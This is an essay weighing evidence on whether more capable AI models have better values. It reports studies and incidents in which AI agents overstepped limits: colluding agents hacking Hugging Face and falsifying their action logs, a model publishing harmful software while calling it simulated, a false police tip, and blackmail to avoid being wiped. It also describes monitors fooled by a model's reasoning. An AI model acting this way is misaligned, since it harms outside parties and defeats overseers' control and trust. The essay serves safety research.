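*distance from people = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]*

The distance between models and people shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people, and at that rate halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than others of their size, especially among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, but nearly all the models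 came out in 2024 or 2025.

Takemoto's study is good evidence that moral judgement improves with capability if improvement means agreeing more closely with the average volunteer. But the average volunteer preferred to save people of high social status, so a model can score better by favouring executives over homeless people. Takemoto also used versions already trained for conversation wherever possible, so the study can't show how size would affect the results without that training. The test measures models' stated choices, and choosing well doesn't require a model to give anything up.

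On other moral questions, the more capable models are further from people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to read 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and rate how wrong each was, from 0 to 4. Psychologists had earlier put the same cases to a representative sample of American adults. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The cases test six "moral foundations" from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

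The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as the Americans did. But on average they judged cruelty, cheating and bullying more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and disgusting acts more leniently. They differed most on loyalty. When Kirgis plotted each model by its pattern of answers, almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller and earlier ones. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, since they rest on few questions and a single human sample.

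The two studies don't contradict each other. Traffic dilemmas test judgments about whose death would be worse, not about loyalty to an employer. A model could come to agree with people about whom to save while disagreeing with them more about the joking employee. The human comparison groups also differed. Takemoto used volunteers from most of the world, while Kirgis used Americans surveyed about ten years earlier.

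The distances don't show which models have better values, because values closer to the average person's aren't necessarily better. An optimist could say that the models in Kirgis's study have wider sympathies than Americans do. Kirgis had predicted a shift of this kind, partly because larger models might naturally extend their concern to more beings. A pessimist could say that the models are drifting further from human values as they become more capable. Kirgis suggests that the gap on loyalty exists because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest. If so, the gap reflects the developers' priorities and is very little evidence of what capable minds tend to value.

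### What models say about themselves

An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points, like the lake in Dalrymple's picture of a basin. If good values are an attractor for capable minds, models from different companies should want to become better, or at least say they do. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports a late 2025 survey that asked 22 models from five companies how they would like to be different.

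The survey covered 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow". Each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it would want developers to give it more of each trait, and then how much it would want less. The survey's author had scored every trait for alignment (how safe and well-meaning it would make an AI) and for capability, and then calculated how strongly the models' answers correlated with these scores.

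"Deceptive" is also an unpleasant word, and a model might reject it for that reason alone. The last column of the table therefore gives the correlation with alignment after controlling for how pleasant the words are.

| Model | Correlation with alignment | Correlation with capability | Correlation with alignment, allowing for pleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
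| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

All 22 models gave answers opposing changes that would make them more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. Otherwise, the companies' models differed sharply. Anthropic's newer flagship gave better answers than its predecessor, while OpenAI's and xAI's newer flagships gave worse answers than theirs. GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had the highest score, 0.73. Across these companies, more capable models did not consistently give better answers.

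The author had been undecided about alignment by default and became more pessimistic after seeing the results. On this reading, most companies' models have good values because the companies aimed for them and succeeded, and models trained differently would express different wishes. A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Grok's scores, and thought that Grok had been moving towards the same friendly character as the other models until xAI deliberately trained it away from that character. The author replied that, if so, the pull towards that character must be weak. The commenter accepted that it might be, and also doubted that a friendly character would be enough to save us, because an AI's idea of friendliness might allow things that we would hate.

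The scoring favours one idea of a good AI, because it counts "obedient" and "docile" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned. A model whose answers matched Dalrymple's hopes for AI would therefore lose points. Most models' answers favoured becoming more helpful and honest but were lukewarm or hostile about becoming more controllable. This combination is alarming to people who worry about AI takeover, but Dalrymple might see it as maturity.

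A model's stated preferences are also a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although it was notorious for flattering its users. Grok 4.1 gave "more scheming" the lowest possible score once and the highest another time.

Models can still describe their own behaviour fairly accurately in some circumstances. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, retrained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Such training can make a model malicious in general even when the examples are not, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on the same questions with correct answers.

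At each stage, the team tried to provoke harmful replies with 320 prompts and kept the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models what they would prefer to do in imaginary situations, and how they would rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. They scored all three measures from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored close to 0 on each. After the wrong answers, the average was 0.71 for harmful replies, 0.92 for stated intentions and 0.62 for self-ratings.

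The correct answers then lowered stated intentions to 0.09 and self-ratings to 0.14, but harmful replies fell only to 0.43. Interviews alone would therefore have suggested that the models were almost fully corrected. The largest model came close, with its harmful replies falling from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models' self-reports greatly overstated their improvement.

The largest model became the most harmful and recovered the best, as we would expect if a more capable model learns more from whatever its trainers teach it, good or bad. But in a parallel experiment that used insecure computer code instead of trivia, the middle-sized model became the most harmful. Three sizes of one model are also too few to establish a rule.

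### Achievement beside conduct

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

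Three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and described how the break-in happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

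About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to fool the program that graded the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how that program worked.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and found reasons to join in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. Agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

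METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. We also can't tell from the report how common honesty was. Most of the agents OpenAI started never joined the others, but many probably never discovered there was anything to join.

A reader of the October manuscripts could not have inferred any of this, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's honesty. The model that wrote the manuscripts may not have taken part in the July attack. Still, the same company's systems produced both within three months, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that great science is a sign of good values.

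Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Throughout the incident, it wrote that everything around it was simulated.

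In July, Anthropic had more or less accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the episode with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It also regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

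The other incidents show different gaps between what a model knew and what it did. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so the first result is weak evidence of conscience. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

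Some facts count in the models' favour. Their exercises required them to break into something, and they lacked the safeguards that released models have. According to Anthropic, they pursued no goals beyond the exercise and made no attempt to hide what they had done, unlike OpenAI's agents. Anthropic also used software to search roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that these actions affected real people and organisations.

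Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other misconduct by Claude, which exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a password-like token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that these cases had done minimal harm and considered them much less serious than the earlier ones.

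IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about a homicide to a local police department. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although it had seen nobody, and it left the fields for a name and contact details blank. Haiku models are among Anthropic's smaller ones, but they can all explain why people shouldn't lie to the police.

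Models at both ends of the capability range have done things they could have identified as wrong. The more capable ones did more damage because they were able to. A weak model that ignores a limit can send a false tip, while a strong one can break into a company. Even if models behaved the same way as they became more capable, each lapse would cause more harm.

### What training changes

Developers try to shape how their models turn out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of improving a model's conduct in invented situations where doing wrong would serve its goal. In one, an AI working to advance American interests learns from company emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair.

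A typical model that chose to blackmail him first wrote that this was "an ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail. It went ahead anyway because being wiped would end its service to American interests.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
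|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this second kind of training | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until the examples included reasons. The result in the last row is the most encouraging. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet the training changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself. This training needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. For this model, learning to say the right thing for the right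 reasons carried over to doing it, at least in simulations.

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Another drawback of training on near-copies of the test was that the model behaved better on the test but not in the broader audit. A developer who trained this way would have a model about as bad as before and a test that could no longer detect the problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and one reason to be careful with reports that a model now behaves perfectly on a well-known test.

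The study also suggests that the blackmail came from writing about AIs in Claude's training data, much of it science fiction in which AIs turn on people. Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model seems to have fallen back on that writing when placed in a story with a plot and tools to use. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

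If this is right, models learned the villainous character from human writing. That complicates Heylighen's argument that models absorb decent values along with language, and it doesn't fit Dalrymple's view that rewards are the main cause of models' bad conduct. Rewards may still explain the cheating of agents whose whole task was to satisfy an automatic marker.

The improvements survived further training by reward, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Byrnes fears training that rewards getting results, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. In a later project, Anthropic had AI agents design alignment training. The early results were promising, but the project also did not establish whether the gains would last through long training by reward on other tasks.

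Other faults have appeared since the blackmail mostly stopped. Case studies from Anthropic describe agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act on their behalf. In some cases, the model worked against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues at the same company showed that some training can carry over to very different situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that this is still not the usual result.

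### How each side reads the record

The survey of 22 models cites Adrià Garriga-Alonso as a defender of the hopeful view. He argues that language models are already naturally aligned, that they act badly only when something temporarily confuses them, and that each generation can help align the next. The advice experiment supports him, because a small amount of text could hardly have taught a model ethics from nothing. The text probably brought out something the model had already learned from human writing.

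Newer models also behave better in some respects. When Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise like the one that went wrong, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The successors did so only after writing that the situation was simulated. They were right this time, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real situation.

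An optimist can add that hundreds of millions of people use these systems every day, mostly without harm. The worst behaviour came from agents told to hack and sometimes from agents given impossible tasks, and people also cheat when they are held to strict targets they cannot meet.

Pessimists reply that someone had to do all this work. The same survey cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thinks current models are reasonably aligned but expects supervision to become harder as they get cleverer, and warns that good behaviour may hide bad goals. On this view, the improvement from 80% to 30% happened because Anthropic noticed a problem and trained against it, and the next company may not bother. A company can correct only the faults it finds, and Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company found this fault only after outsiders had installed the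 harmful software.

Pessimists better explain why different companies' models differ, since a strong natural tendency towards good values should have appeared in all of them, but optimists better explain why good conduct is fairly easy to teach. The two explanations are compatible, because human writing may give every language model a usable idea of goodness while its developer's choices largely determine whether it acts on that idea.

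A better test would separate the effects of capability from the effects of the developer's efforts. Researchers could give models of several sizes the same moral training, put each in a situation where it could gain by doing wrong, and see whether the larger ones behaved better. Takemoto compared models of different sizes but asked only for opinions. Vaugrante and colleagues gave models of three sizes the same training, but that training consisted of trivia and code, and they measured harmful replies to provocation. The incidents involved real actions, but the models in them differed in training as well as in size.

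Such a test would have to use situations that the models couldn't recognise as tests, and researchers would want to know why each model acted as it did, which is becoming harder to find out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic showed the Mythos 5 incident to some of its new monitoring systems, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed it because they too were misled by the model's talk of a simulation. But METR could tell that the agents in July knew they were exceeding their task only because the agents had written it down.
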